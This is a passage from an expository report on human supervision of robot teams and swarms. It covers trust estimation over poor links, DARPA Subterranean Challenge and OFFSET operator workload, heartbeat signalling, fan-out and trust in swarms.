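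Missing results do less harm when they are missing at random. If the leader sees half of the successes and half of the failures, trust takes longer to settle but ends up at the same level. Trust becomes biased when the leader sees one kind of result more often than the other. With the weights used here, trust in a robot that is 90 per cent reliable settles at 0.75 if successes and failures are equally likely to be seen, but at 0.90 if a failure is only a third as likely to be seen as a success.

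Similarly, the Patriot crews never learned of the errors the system made in operational tests, so an estimator that used the test records would have predicted far less trust than the crews had.

A robot can also log its own results incorrectly. For example, it might miss a man behind a glass partition, report "no persons found" and log the search as a success. When the squad finds him, the leader counts the search as a failure and stops believing the robot's reports, but the robot keeps them short because its log shows no failure.

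One remedy is to count only the results that the person has probably seen, but the robot must then again estimate what people notice. Another is to infer trust from what people do, as Chen and colleagues' robot did when it treated an intervention as a sign of low trust. This works regardless of which results the person has seen, but they must be able to see the robot and step in, and a degraded link may prevent both. An occasional direct question gives a cruder estimate but is less likely to mislead the robot. The answer would also reflect what the squad leader has heard about the robot from other soldiers, which no robot's log contains.

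## Underground robots and one supervisor in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge

The squad leader in the last example sees few of the robot's results because the link is poor. The problem is worse underground, where rock blocks radio and a robot can lose contact by turning a corner. Between 2018 and 2021, DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, ran a competition in which teams of robots searched tunnels, underground city structures and caves. Only one person could direct each team's robots.

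DARPA had deliberately limited communication once before, in the 2015 finals of its Robotics Challenge, where robots drove a vehicle, opened a door and used tools in a mock disaster site. Once a robot was indoors, the organisers cut its fast link for up to 30 seconds at a time and left it a permanent channel of 9,600 bits per second, close to the 10-kilobit link in the earlier examples. Each team had only one robot. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) mentions a team in the 2013 trials that controlled its single humanoid from a centre with at least six screens. In the Subterranean Challenge, one person supervised several robots, and the timing of link failures depended on the terrain rather than the organisers.

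Kottege, Williams and colleagues describe the rules and the course in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (2023). After rounds in a research coal mine and an unfinished nuclear power plant, eight teams competed in September 2021 in a large cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. Each had 60 minutes to find 40 hidden objects, which DARPA called artefacts. These included backpacks, mobile phones, pockets of carbon dioxide and heated mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team scored a point each time its supervisor correctly reported an object's type and gave its position to within five metres. A cap on the number of reports (40 by one team's account, 45 by another's) discouraged guessing.

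### How the robots stayed in touch

The team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used two four-legged robots, two tracked robots and two drones that rode on the tracked robots' backs. The tracked robots also dropped radio relays along the route to extend the network. Each relay then turned itself upright and raised its antennas. The supervisor chose where to drop each one, because a relay in the wrong place could block a narrow tunnel.

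Every ground robot built a map and exchanged map sections with any robot or base station it could reach. Two robots that met could therefore continue each other's unfinished searches and divide up new ones, even if neither could reach the supervisor. In the final run, the map sections totaled about 21.5 megabytes per robot. Sending that much over a 10-kilobit-per-second link would take almost five hours, so the method depends on periods when the robots have a much faster connection.

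CSIRO's software sent each status message and live video update only once, since a newer one would soon replace any that failed to arrive. It stored map sections and object reports until another robot or the base station had received them. A robot with undelivered data could take on a "return to synchronise" task, heading towards the base until it had delivered everything. A closer robot with a copy of the data could take over the task.

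This arrangement let CSIRO recover data from a robot that had fallen over. Another robot passed close enough to collect the data and later sent it to the base, giving the team its last point with under 30 seconds left. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), that brought CSIRO level with CERBERUS on 23 points. CERBERUS won the $2 million first prize because it had reported its last object earlier.

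The University of Colorado's team, MARBLE, came third with 18 points. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team's network sent object reports ahead of maps and gave camera pictures low priority. Each robot broadcast a message every second with its own latest information and that of its neighbours, so news could reach the base through a robot in between. A robot that lost contact kept exploring. It turned back once it had three unreported objects, or after five minutes of exploring with at least one.

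A coloured ring around each robot on the CSIRO supervisor's map also showed, among other things, what percentage of the robot's data had not yet reached the base. The squad leader with the one-line handset has no such figure and can't tell whether a report is complete.

### Fourteen minutes of human control

Colorado's robots operated autonomously for most of the 60-minute final run. The supervisor took over by joystick five times, for a total of 18 minutes. Two of these interventions, which together lasted 14 minutes, accounted for nearly all of the interventions' effect on the outcome.

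About three minutes into the run, the supervisor spent four minutes steering a four-legged robot through a narrow cave passage. At 22 minutes, the supervisor began driving another through thick fog in the tunnel section. This took ten minutes, using compressed images that arrived about once a second. Each robot then resumed exploring on its own. Biggie and colleagues attribute two objects to the passage and six to the fog, although a table in their paper swaps the two figures. Either way, eight of the team's 18 points came from places the robots would not enter on their own.

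The robots could have entered both areas. Biggie and Heckman, in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, traced the refusals to cautious settings the team had chosen before the run. The planning software kept the robot a fixed distance from obstacles, and the passage was too narrow for that margin. In the fog, the software found a route but rejected it because it predicted too little new space beyond. The supervisor knew that narrow cave passages often open out, and that the second robot had little left to explore elsewhere. Losing that robot would not have ended the mission. A supervisor who assumed the refusals meant the way was impassable would have left both areas unsearched, so it helped to know why the robots stopped as well as where.

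The eight points may overstate what the supervisor added, because the robots might have found something else in those 14 minutes. But the area covered had stopped growing before the fog intervention and rose sharply afterwards. Biggie and Heckman also compared the run with a simulation without human input, in which the robots explored about as much of the urban section but much less of the tunnel and cave. This comparison suggests that the supervisor helped, but with only one simulation and one real run, it doesn't establish by how much.

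In a third intervention, the supervisor spent more than three minutes trying to drive a robot down a staircase but failed because the connection kept dropping. Direct control needs a steady connection, which is hardest to get in the deepest parts of the course.

The supervisor's attention was also limited. Because the network had spare capacity, the team had switched on live pictures from the four-legged robots, and the supervisor spotted five objects in them that the robots' own detectors had missed. The robots also passed six objects that nobody reported. The base had received information about three of these, but the supervisor was too busy to notice. The other three were in places without a connection, so a better network could have helped only with those.

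### A software assistant for the supervisor

A team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tried to use software to reduce the demands on the supervisor's attention. JPL's *Multi-Robot Operations for Exploration of Subterranean Environment* notes that an operator would struggle to control two or three robots at once underground, let alone eight to 15. The supervisor also had to prepare the robots. In the earlier rounds, a colleague had guided the supervisor through paper checklists, but DARPA then cut the number of people allowed in the staging area from ten to five.

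The assistant, Copilot, took over the checklists. Setting up and launching four robots involved about 60 tasks. Copilot stored each task's expected duration, deadline and prerequisites, and recalculated the schedule every 1.5 seconds. It carried out many tasks itself, checked the results and retried failures before reporting them. The supervisor still had to approve each robot's entry into the course. Kaufmann and colleagues found that an early version meant the supervisor no longer had to remember tasks but had to click and confirm more often, so they automated more of the work.

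In one preliminary run at the final event, the team launched six robots in 5 minutes 31 seconds. In the urban round of 2020, launching a single robot had taken longer than that on average. A redesigned screen also reduced the time needed to check one possible object from about 90 seconds to a target of 15. The supervisor could then check more objects in the same time, so the team let the robots report objects detected with lower confidence.

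The team changed its interface, automation and procedures between the two events, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from Copilot. A fast launch didn't guarantee a good result either, as JPL's team finished fifth with 13 points. Copilot did change how the supervisor paid attention. Kaufmann and colleagues report that once each robot's health and tasks appeared side by side, the operator trusted the display enough to ignore a robot until a critical task came up. This is a sensible way to divide attention if a robot in trouble can raise an alert.

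### Twelve missions with and without an operator

Every team in the competition had a supervisor, so its results could not show what a supervisor adds. CSIRO's team tested this separately in 16 missions totalling ten hours, reported in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022). Four were hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland, all with an operator, in which the robots and operators found 16 of 44 objects. The operators drove robots by hand for only 3.6 per cent of the time. This suggested that the robots might manage without an operator, so the researchers designed the other 12 missions, each half an hour long, to find out.

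These missions took place over three days at a CSIRO site in Brisbane, with a new course and 16 hidden objects each day. Most missions used three robots, and two used four. Two expert operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, worked in separate sessions. In the first mission of each session, the operator could direct the robots freely. In the second, on the same course, the operator started the robots and could then only watch them and check the objects they reported. In the table, the first three rows and the number of stops are totals, and the times are averages.

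| | With operator control | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled by all robots | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Safety-related stops | 2 | 3 |
| Time to first object | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| From robot's detection to operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| From review to report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

With operator control, the teams found 11 per cent more objects, covered 11 per cent more ground and travelled 14 per cent further. (Robinson and colleagues give slightly lower percentages because they divide by the average of the two conditions.) The operators steered the robots directly for only about two minutes per half-hour mission. They mostly set priorities, such as which area to search first, and left the robots to work out how to carry them out.

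Some of the nine extra objects may not have come from directing the robots. When operators had control, they could also correct an object's type or position before reporting it, and one operator scored at least one point that way. When the robots were autonomous, operators could only accept or reject the robot's version. The order of the missions favored the autonomous condition, since operators checked those robots' finds on a course they had just searched. The difference in stops is too small to mean much.

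The researchers had also placed the radio relays in advance, so contact was reasonably good throughout. In the real competition, placing relays was one of the supervisor's jobs, and CSIRO's robots could not have built their network unless the supervisor did it. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how a team copes with a bad link, when an operator could help less often but each intervention might matter more.

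Operator control was clearly slower. The last two rows add up to about 3 minutes 24 seconds between a robot detecting an object and the operator reporting it, compared with 1 minute 39 seconds when the operator only checked finds. Nobody had told the operators to hurry, and part of the gap must come from the corrections they were allowed to make. But if the object were an injured person, an extra delay of nearly two minutes could be serious. Robinson and colleagues suggest giving operators fewer robots, or having them stop directing robots and concentrate on responding quickly.

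Another option is to share the work among several operators. Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches*, describe a system designed for this, drawing on Carnegie Mellon University's experience in the competition. They quote DARPA's analysis of the final, which called the human teammate "often the critical performance limiter". In their system, each robot takes commands from one control station at a time, and no one else can take it over until that station releases it. The operator can choose how much a robot does for itself, from full manual control to free exploration, and the screen offers only the commands possible at that moment.

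Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise at a required level of performance. Colorado limited itself to four robots so that the supervisor could deal with problems on any of them. One of CSIRO's operators also thought four was the limit for a half-hour mission on a course of that size. JPL's team tested with as many as 11 but preferred six, mainly because more would have overloaded the radio network. These limits applied to robots that needed individual attention and sent back detailed maps, unlike the swarms of more than a hundred vehicles in DARPA's later OFFSET trials.

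### What the operators thought they had added

The operators rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could direct the robots. But they rated their performance about the same in both conditions, even though they had found nine more objects when they had control. In interviews, they often described their help as minor or unnecessary. After watching the robots work alone, they said they trusted the robots more and would step in less often. One concluded that it was best to "just leave them be" unless there was a clear reason to intervene.

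That advice fits some of the missions. In two of the six pairs, the robots found as many objects alone as with an operator: 15 in the first pair and 16 in the second. With an operator, they reached that total more than 11 minutes sooner in the first pair but four minutes later in the second. All nine extra objects found with operator control came from the other four pairs, where the teams found 59 of 64 objects with control and 50 without. An operator who stopped intervening after one of the tied pairs would have had good reason to, based on that course, but would have missed objects on other courses.

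Watching the robots would raise an operator's trust too far because the operator sees successes more often than failures. Robots splitting up sensibly or squeezing through a gap are visible, but nothing appears on the screen when a robot walks past a rope without detecting it. In the last section's trust model, this bias makes trust settle too high. Interventions are also easier to criticise than to credit. The operators remembered a cave run in which they took control and made the robots roll over, but nobody remembers an object that the robots would have missed without an intervention.

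The operators still expected to help, however, in narrow gaps, in places where a robot might fall, and when the robots had overlooked a whole section of the course. One said the robots were more capable than expected but "probably not as efficient as when I can jump in". Trust that varies with the situation is better than a general policy of stepping in or staying out. To judge how much to trust the robots, the operators would also need to see what the robots had missed. The experimenters had a list of all 96 objects, so they could have shown each operator the missed ones. A real search has no such list, so exercises with known answers are the best place to learn when to intervene.

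The sample was only two operators, both expert members of the team, who knew the robots far better than most soldiers or rescue workers would. A newcomer might have intervened more and done more harm.

### What a supervisor can infer from silence

One operator complained that a robot with a motor fault gave no alert. The only way to discover the fault was to check on the robot and notice that it had not moved. Until then, the supervisor would probably have assumed it was working.

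How safe is that assumption? Suppose a robot has failed at 10 per cent of the moments when a supervisor might wonder about it, and that it sends a message only when it fails. In 1,000 such moments, it has failed in 100 and is working in 900. With a perfect link, all 100 failures would produce a message, and silence would prove that the robot was working. With a link that is down 30 per cent of the time, 30 of the failure messages are lost:

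- Silent moments: 900 + 30 = 930
- Chance that a silent robot has failed: 30 ÷ 930 = 3 per cent

If the link is down 80 per cent of the time, 80 failure messages are lost:

- Silent moments: 900 + 80 = 980
- Chance that a silent robot has failed: 80 ÷ 980 = 8 per cent

On the bad link, silence lowers the estimated chance of failure only from 10 to 8 per cent, so the supervisor has learned almost nothing. The screen looks the same on either link, so a supervisor who has learned on a good link to take silence as a sign that nothing has failed will trust the robot too much on a bad one.

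The robot can instead send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still working. A heartbeat that arrives confirms that the robot was working when it sent the signal, and a missing one is a warning. The table compares the two methods for the same robot.

| Link down | Chance of failure after silence, if the robot reports only failures | Chance of failure after one missing heartbeat | How often a heartbeat arrives |
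|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 100 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 3 per cent | 27 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 8 per cent | 12 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | never |

Even on the link that is down 80 per cent of the time, nearly one check in five confirms that the robot is working, which the first method can never do on a faulty link. Heartbeats also show the state of the link. Colorado's robots sent one every second, and the software marked a robot as offline when its signals stopped. Signals from one distant robot mostly arrived within 5 per cent of the expected time, so a gap of several seconds would have been easy to notice.

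A 100-byte heartbeat every second would use 8 per cent of a 10-kilobit-per-second link, and four robots would use almost a third of it. One heartbeat every ten seconds would use less than 1 per cent per robot. The supervisor doesn't have to read them, because the display can show the time since the last one. A robot that sent only messages likely to change a decision would suppress most of its heartbeats, so designers need to exempt heartbeats from that rule.

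The content of the signal matters too. A robot with a burnt-out motor may still have a working radio, and a heartbeat from that radio would falsely reassure the supervisor. A report of distance travelled, such as "moved 12 metres in the last minute", would expose the fault. A fall can also break the radio, and robots tend to fall on difficult ground, where the link may already be poor. Failure messages are therefore more likely to be lost than the link's average loss rate suggests, which makes silence even less reassuring than the 3 per cent above implies.

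Underground, ten missing heartbeats in a row may be hardly better evidence that a robot has failed than one, because a robot that has gone behind a rock wall loses every heartbeat until it comes out again. If the link instead dropped each heartbeat at random 30 per cent of the time, three missing in a row would raise the chance of failure to 80 per cent.

An agreed time for renewing contact works better in that situation. Before a robot goes out of range, it could send "Back in contact by minute 25". Suppose the robot fails on 100 of 1,000 trips and, when working, meets its deadline 95 per cent of the time. It would then be late on 45 of the other 900 trips, so after a missed deadline the probability that it has failed is 100 ÷ 145, or 69 per cent. The quality of the link inside the tunnel doesn't affect this figure, because a working robot returns to where the link works. Colorado's rule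 for returning with unreported objects came close to this, but a robot that had found nothing had no reason to turn back, so its supervisor could not tell whether the tunnel was empty or the robot had broken down.

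## One commander and more than a hundred vehicles in DARPA's OFFSET trials

A supervisor with a hundred robots can't stop to find out why each silent one has stopped communicating, as they could with four. They have to direct groups and leave individual vehicles to software. DARPA tested whether one person could work this way in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, which held field exercises from 2018 to 2021, mostly in mock towns on military bases where soldiers train for urban combat. Two teams each built a complete system, one led by Raytheon BBN with Oregon State University and the company SIFT, and the other led by Northrop Grumman. Both "swarms" were mixtures of small drones and wheeled robots that carried out separate tasks, rather than each following its neighbours as in a flock.

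The last exercise took place in November 2021 at a Fort Campbell site about 300 metres across, with some 45 buildings. The vehicles had to scout the town, find important targets and secure them. Printed tags, which the vehicles' cameras could read, represented civilians, gunmen, bombs and clues. Some tags had Bluetooth transmitters that could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to abandon its task until a simulated medic revived it.

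### Commanding by plays

In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Julie Adams, who led the workload research on the Raytheon team, compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play, adjusts it slightly and lets the players run it. The team prepared a plan of plays before each mission. The commander released them in phases and added new ones as information came in.

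*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes a common play, surveilling a building. The commander selects the building, and a program called the dispatcher finds the nearest free drones with suitable cameras. Four inspect the walls and a fifth inspects the roof. Each drone plans its own path and flies back to the launch area when it finishes.

Northrop Grumman's operator drew symbols on a map. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) explain that the software broke each play into jobs and offered them to the vehicles. Each vehicle replied with a bid based on its distance, battery and condition, and a central program chose among the bids.

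The Raytheon commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. Vehicles on the same play shared a colour. Side panels listed the current plays and known threats, and a voice announced exceptions such as "Surveil failed". Pointing at a vehicle brought up its battery level, equipment, current task and whether its data were up to date.

### What the commander no longer knows

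The commander could look up any vehicle but had no time to look up all of them. Without checking, the commander did not know which drone was at a given building, what route it had taken or why it had left. A drone flew home if it had finished its task, if its battery was low or if a tag had neutralised it, and the commander could not tell which from its return alone. The highest workload reading in the exercise came while a commander was trying to work out which returning vehicles had finished and which had been neutralised, and what was happening to others stuck above the launch area.

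Checking a vehicle did not always resolve doubts about it. Satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres. The Raytheon vehicles communicated through a mobile-phone-type network that needed a clear line to its base station, so they lost contact behind or inside buildings. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises, but found the pictures too poor and the links too unreliable for it to help much outdoors. Northrop Grumman's vehicles could relay messages for one another, and the company's display marked a vehicle's status as unknown after seven seconds without a heartbeat signal.

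One Raytheon commander said "We were flying blind" about a period when the team kept issuing plays even though the displayed positions were at least half a minute old. At an assumed speed of five metres per second, a drone covers 150 metres in half a minute, which is half the width of the site. Plays can still work with such old data because the vehicles navigate on their own, but the commander can't tell whether a street still needs a drone or already has three.

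### How often the commanders were overloaded

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the Raytheon team's two commanders at Fort Campbell. They collected data in 12 of the team's 20 shifts. Because of rain, the team ran four of those 12 in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles.

About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate five kinds of workload (cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical), as well as stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these data into an estimate of overall workload from 0 to 100, with 60 as the threshold for overload.

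| | Estimates | In overload | Share | Longest unbroken spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1 per cent | 4 min 15 s |
| 16 November, visitors watching | 432 | 70 | 16.2 per cent | 2 min 10 s |
| 16 November, after most visitors left | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7 per cent | 3 min 35 s |
| 17 November, high wind and network failures | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1 per cent | 4 min 15 s |

The commanders' estimated workload was in the overload range for about 31 minutes of 17 hours, spread over eight of the 12 shifts, and never fell low enough to count as underload. On 16 November the team wanted to show DARPA's guests as many moving vehicles as possible, so the commander stepped in early to free blocked vehicles instead of letting them get free on their own.

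The longest spell came on 17 November, after repeated network failures, when the commander was trying to get a restarted system to accept plays for 30 virtual vehicles. The number of vehicles had little to do with it. Dealing with system problems, which can happen with a swarm of any size, seems to have taken more effort than commanding a large swarm that was working.

The commander's own workload ratings did not capture the overload, which occurred between 12:44 and 12:48. On a 100-point scale, the commander rated overall workload at 18 at 12:34 and 30 at 12:50. The experimenter had planned to ask for a rating at 12:40 but was distracted and missed it. Across all shifts, commanders' ratings averaged 33, compared with 47 for the sensor-based estimates.

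The sensor-based figures are also rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed value for visual workload, which was probably one of the largest demands of the job. That value was an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter failed in every shift, and they replaced its bad readings with random values in a realistic range. Stress also raised the commanders' heart rates, which the algorithm partly counted as physical work. Because the fixed visual value could hide peaks and stress could create false ones, the true share of time in overload might be higher or lower than 3.1 per cent. The timing of the changes is better evidence, because the estimates generally rose when the commanders were creating plays or dealing with faults.

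### What counts as supervising a hundred vehicles

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots, but this depends partly on whether virtual vehicles count. Oregon State University reports that up to 250 vehicles were deployed at once, but Brown and Adams put the team's entire real fleet at 183, so the rest must have been virtual. On the main days of the study, the team set out between 81 and 93 real vehicles for a single commander and added at least 30 virtual ones. Its largest line-up included 140 real vehicles, but two commanders shared that shift.

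Virtual vehicles take as much effort to command as real ones, so a study of workload can reasonably include them. But in this system they could not block one another and always started the tasks they received, so they produced fewer of the problems that took up the commanders' time.

The commander also did less than "supervise" might suggest. Their job was to choose and adjust plays, often at a team leader's request, while other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the dispatcher. Both commanders had worked on the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week, so a soldier with only a short course of training would probably find the job harder. The enemy consisted of tags that a simple camera program could identify. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more false identifications could increase the workload. A live enemy could also jam the network,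 hide, or set out decoys to draw the commander's attention.

One operator on Northrop Grumman's team controlled a larger group of 174 vehicles at once (84 in the air and 90 on the ground). The operator could start a mission with as few as nine plays and 14 areas, routes and points sketched on the map. Taranta and colleagues judged that the operator stayed sufficiently aware of the situation during runs of up to three and a half hours, but they reported no workload measurements and left a full user study for later.

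That operator also had help from a separate commander who made the plan, a "health engineer" who diagnosed faults in individual vehicles, and a field officer who led eight or nine people who moved, repaired and watched over the machines. Counting everyone, there were about 14 vehicles per person. Some of those jobs existed only because of cheap hardware and the safety rules of a trial, and Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field staff to shrink. The health engineer is harder to exclude from the count, because that person did much of the checking of individual vehicles that plays were supposed to make unnecessary.

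The task was also easier than the full scenario. The ground robots could not steer precisely enough to enter buildings on their own, so the Northrop Grumman team mostly took part in the opening reconnaissance. If it had also raided buildings, the operator would have had to coordinate the vehicles much more closely.

### Why fan-out has no single value

Taranta and colleagues cite earlier research in which one operator could command eight to 12 robots. In the Subterranean Challenge, the teams' preferred limits were four to six. These figures for fan-out, or robots per supervisor, differ so widely because the tasks differ. A standard formula shows how:

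fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below the required level. Interaction time is how much attention it then needs. Suppose a drone can work alone for ten minutes (600 seconds) and a play takes 30 seconds to issue. All the times are invented, but the play sends out five drones, like the building surveillance above:

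- If the dispatcher picks the five drones, each takes 6 seconds of the commander's time: 606 ÷ 6 = 101 drones
- If the commander has to pick and instruct each drone separately, each takes 30 seconds: 630 ÷ 30 = 21 drones
- If the dispatcher picks them but one drone in ten then needs two minutes of help, each takes an average of 18 seconds: 618 ÷ 18 = 34 drones

The same person could therefore supervise 101, 34 or 21 of the same drones. Even a modest rate of problems cuts the capacity that plays provide by two-thirds. This may help explain why the underground teams used so few robots.

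The formula also assumes that demands arrive one at a time, but a network failure affects every vehicle at once. A commander who could handle ten faults over an hour may be unable to handle ten in a minute. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, likewise consider a universal limit impractical, because the limit varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

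Some designs are meant to let a person command any number of vehicles in the same way. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, let an OFFSET operator shade areas of a map to search or avoid. The vehicles then divided their time among the areas and continued the same instruction when some dropped out. The researchers tested this with up to 50 simulated vehicles and fewer real ones. Interaction time hardly grows with the size of such a swarm. But because the operator does not have to respond to a loss, the display needs to show how thinly the remaining vehicles are covering the area. Otherwise, the operator may assume that the search is still as thorough as it was at the start.

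### When the swarm changes size

The number of vehicles changed constantly at Fort Campbell, as batteries ran down after 10 to 20 minutes and tags neutralised whole groups. Hunt and colleagues studied how such changes affect the person watching. They recruited 34 participants online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and participants then named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

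In the first experiment, 16 people watched clips of between four and 20 drones, with the number staying the same or changing by two between clips. When a clip had two fewer drones than the one before, they generally rated their workload the same as or higher than when the number had not changed. When it had two more, they rated their workload the same or lower. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as evidence that workload lingers after a harder task and that easing people into a larger swarm helps. These small changes had little effect on accuracy.

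The second experiment had 18 participants and used up to 24 drones, with the number changing by up to 16. The same pattern appeared after changes of four drones, though less clearly for reductions. Both effects on workload disappeared after changes of eight or more. Accuracy now fell after large increases and improved after large reductions.

Hunt and colleagues think a large jump startles people into a mental reset. However, they had predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from its usual level, and the ratings moved closer to it. A simpler explanation for the whole pattern is that people repeat a rating when the change seems too small to justify a new one. Someone who has just given ten drones a 4, for example, may give eight drones a 4 as well. The same habit would keep ratings low after a small increase, but would not affect them after a change too large to ignore. Accuracy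 stayed steady after small changes, which fits this explanation but does not rule out lingering effort. Measuring heart rate or pupil size could help separate the two.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could ease operators into larger swarms with small increases and use large changes to clear lingering workload. Small increases carry little risk, but large ones are hard to recommend because they reduced accuracy and several participants said they caused stress or panic.

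It is also uncertain how far the results apply to a commander, because participants only watched for a missing drone, which software can do by detecting the loss of its regular status signal. A commander who loses ten drones has to decide whether to replace them, change the plan or find out what stopped them. Those decisions may keep workload high for much longer than a memory of the previous clip would.

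### Trust in a vehicle, a model or the whole swarm

A commander who sees one drone fail has to decide how much to trust the others. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) cites studies in which people tended to trust or distrust a whole system instead of judging each part by its own record. One unreliable part can therefore lower trust in reliable ones, which researchers call the pull-down effect. Expertise may limit this effect. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones.

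Distrusting the whole swarm when one vehicle fails can be reasonable, depending on how the vehicles are connected. In a flock, each drone adjusts to its neighbours, so one faulty drone can pull the rest off course. *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020) tested a swarm of this kind. When one drone failed, 41 per cent of participants identified it from odd behaviour among the drones around it, and only 17 per cent from its own movement. Participants who trusted the whole flock less had good reason to, because all of it was flying badly. Trust recovered once software limited the faulty drone's influence on the others.

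People may need time to notice such a problem. In *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020), participants' judgements of whether faulty robots were affecting the swarm were correct 55 per cent of the time in the first scenario, but 96 and 89 per cent in the two later ones, as errors built up. Their trust in the faulty swarm was clearly lower only in the later scenarios.

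People may also judge a swarm by the wrong evidence. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms with Varied Levels*, a study of simulated foraging, found that people tended to base their decisions on a swarm's physical characteristics because they could not clearly see how well it was doing its task.

The OFFSET vehicles mostly worked on separate tasks, so one vehicle's breakdown was weaker evidence about the others unless they shared its cause. On 17 November, in gusts of 28 miles per hour, drones of one older model, the 3DR Solo, began falling soon after launch. The commander tried to recall every Solo. The team's main explanation was that the wind had tilted the Solos beyond their configured limits. If that was correct, it made sense to distrust all the Solos, because those that had not yet fallen were also in danger, but not the whole swarm, because other vehicles might have coped.

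A commander can reach that judgement from very few failures. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the wind is too strong for a model. If it is, half of the drones of that model fail, and if not, 2 per cent do (all invented figures):

- After the first drone fails: 0.05 × 0.5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 57 per cent chance of a shared fault
- After the first two both fail: 0.05 × 0.5² ÷ (0.05 × 0.5² + 0.95 × 0.02²) = 97 per cent

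To make this inference, the commander has to know that the two drones are the same model. A display that groups vehicles only by play could hide which drones are the same model, since the dispatcher may assign different models to the same play.

Trust in the dispatcher matters more than trust in any vehicle, because the dispatcher's choices affect every play. One of the Raytheon commanders lost that trust when the dispatcher assigned real and virtual drones to the same requests. The commander had orders to launch only virtual drones, and a mistake could have endangered the safety crew near the real ones. The commander picked each drone by hand instead, and described feeling "red lined" by the work. The distrust was well founded, but in the fan-out example above, picking by hand cuts the number of drones one person can supervise from 101 to 21. A setting that restricted the dispatcher to virtual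 drones would probably have let the commander return to using plays.

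## Why trust is harder between groups of people and groups of robots

The Raytheon team's other commander could learn about the dispatcher's fault by running into it (direct experience) or by hearing about it from a colleague (indirect experience). The larger the group, the more its members depend on teammates' reports, because nobody can work with every robot.

### Counting the models

One person and one robot need two mental models, one of each other member. In a team of four people and four robots, each of the eight members needs a model of each of the other seven, for a total of 8 × 7 = 56 models. The people hold 16 models of robots and 12 of one another, and the robots hold 16 models of people and 12 of one another. If the models share one communication channel equally, each model's share falls from 1/2 in the pair to 1/56 in the team.

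Army plans involve larger groups. Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe one design for a future US armoured platoon with two sections, each made up of one crewed vehicle and two robotic ones. Two people operate each vehicle, a seventh may command the section, and everyone rides in the crewed vehicle. The table shows how the count grows. The message time is how long a 100-byte status message takes to send when the 10-kilobit link is divided equally among the models.

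| Team | Models | Time to send one message | Beliefs about others' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person, 1 robot | 2 | 0.16 seconds | 2 |
| 4 people, 4 robots | 56 | 4.5 seconds | 392 |
| Army section: 7 people, 2 robots | 72 | 5.8 seconds | 576 |
| Army platoon: 14 people, 4 robots | 306 | 24 seconds | 5,202 |

The last column counts beliefs such as "the gunner thinks the second robot is still working". These beliefs matter because a useful warning depends on knowing what the other person has missed.

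Assuming equal shares is pessimistic for the radio, because one broadcast can update seven models at once. Eight members can each broadcast a status message in a total of 0.64 seconds. But if a soldier receives a message from each of the seven others every minute, and each takes five seconds to read, the soldier spends 35 seconds of that minute reading. A broadcast also can't leave out what a particular recipient already knows.

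If a new robot replaces one of the eight members, the team has to rebuild 14 of the 56 models, seven that the others hold of the newcomer and seven that the newcomer holds of them. If a broken link separates the four people from the four robots, the 32 models that the people and robots hold of each other go out of date at the same time.

*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) covers teams that form on the spot, so members have little chance to learn about one another first. Its researchers expect members to judge each other's capability, predictability and integrity from what they see and what teammates report. Of the study's 22 participants, 15 had no experience with robots, so they would start with very little to go on. A robot also needs a starting assumption about strangers. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) suggests that it could assume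 people will act in the team's interest until it observes or hears otherwise. Members could share the reputations they form, although two observers may reach different views of the same teammate.

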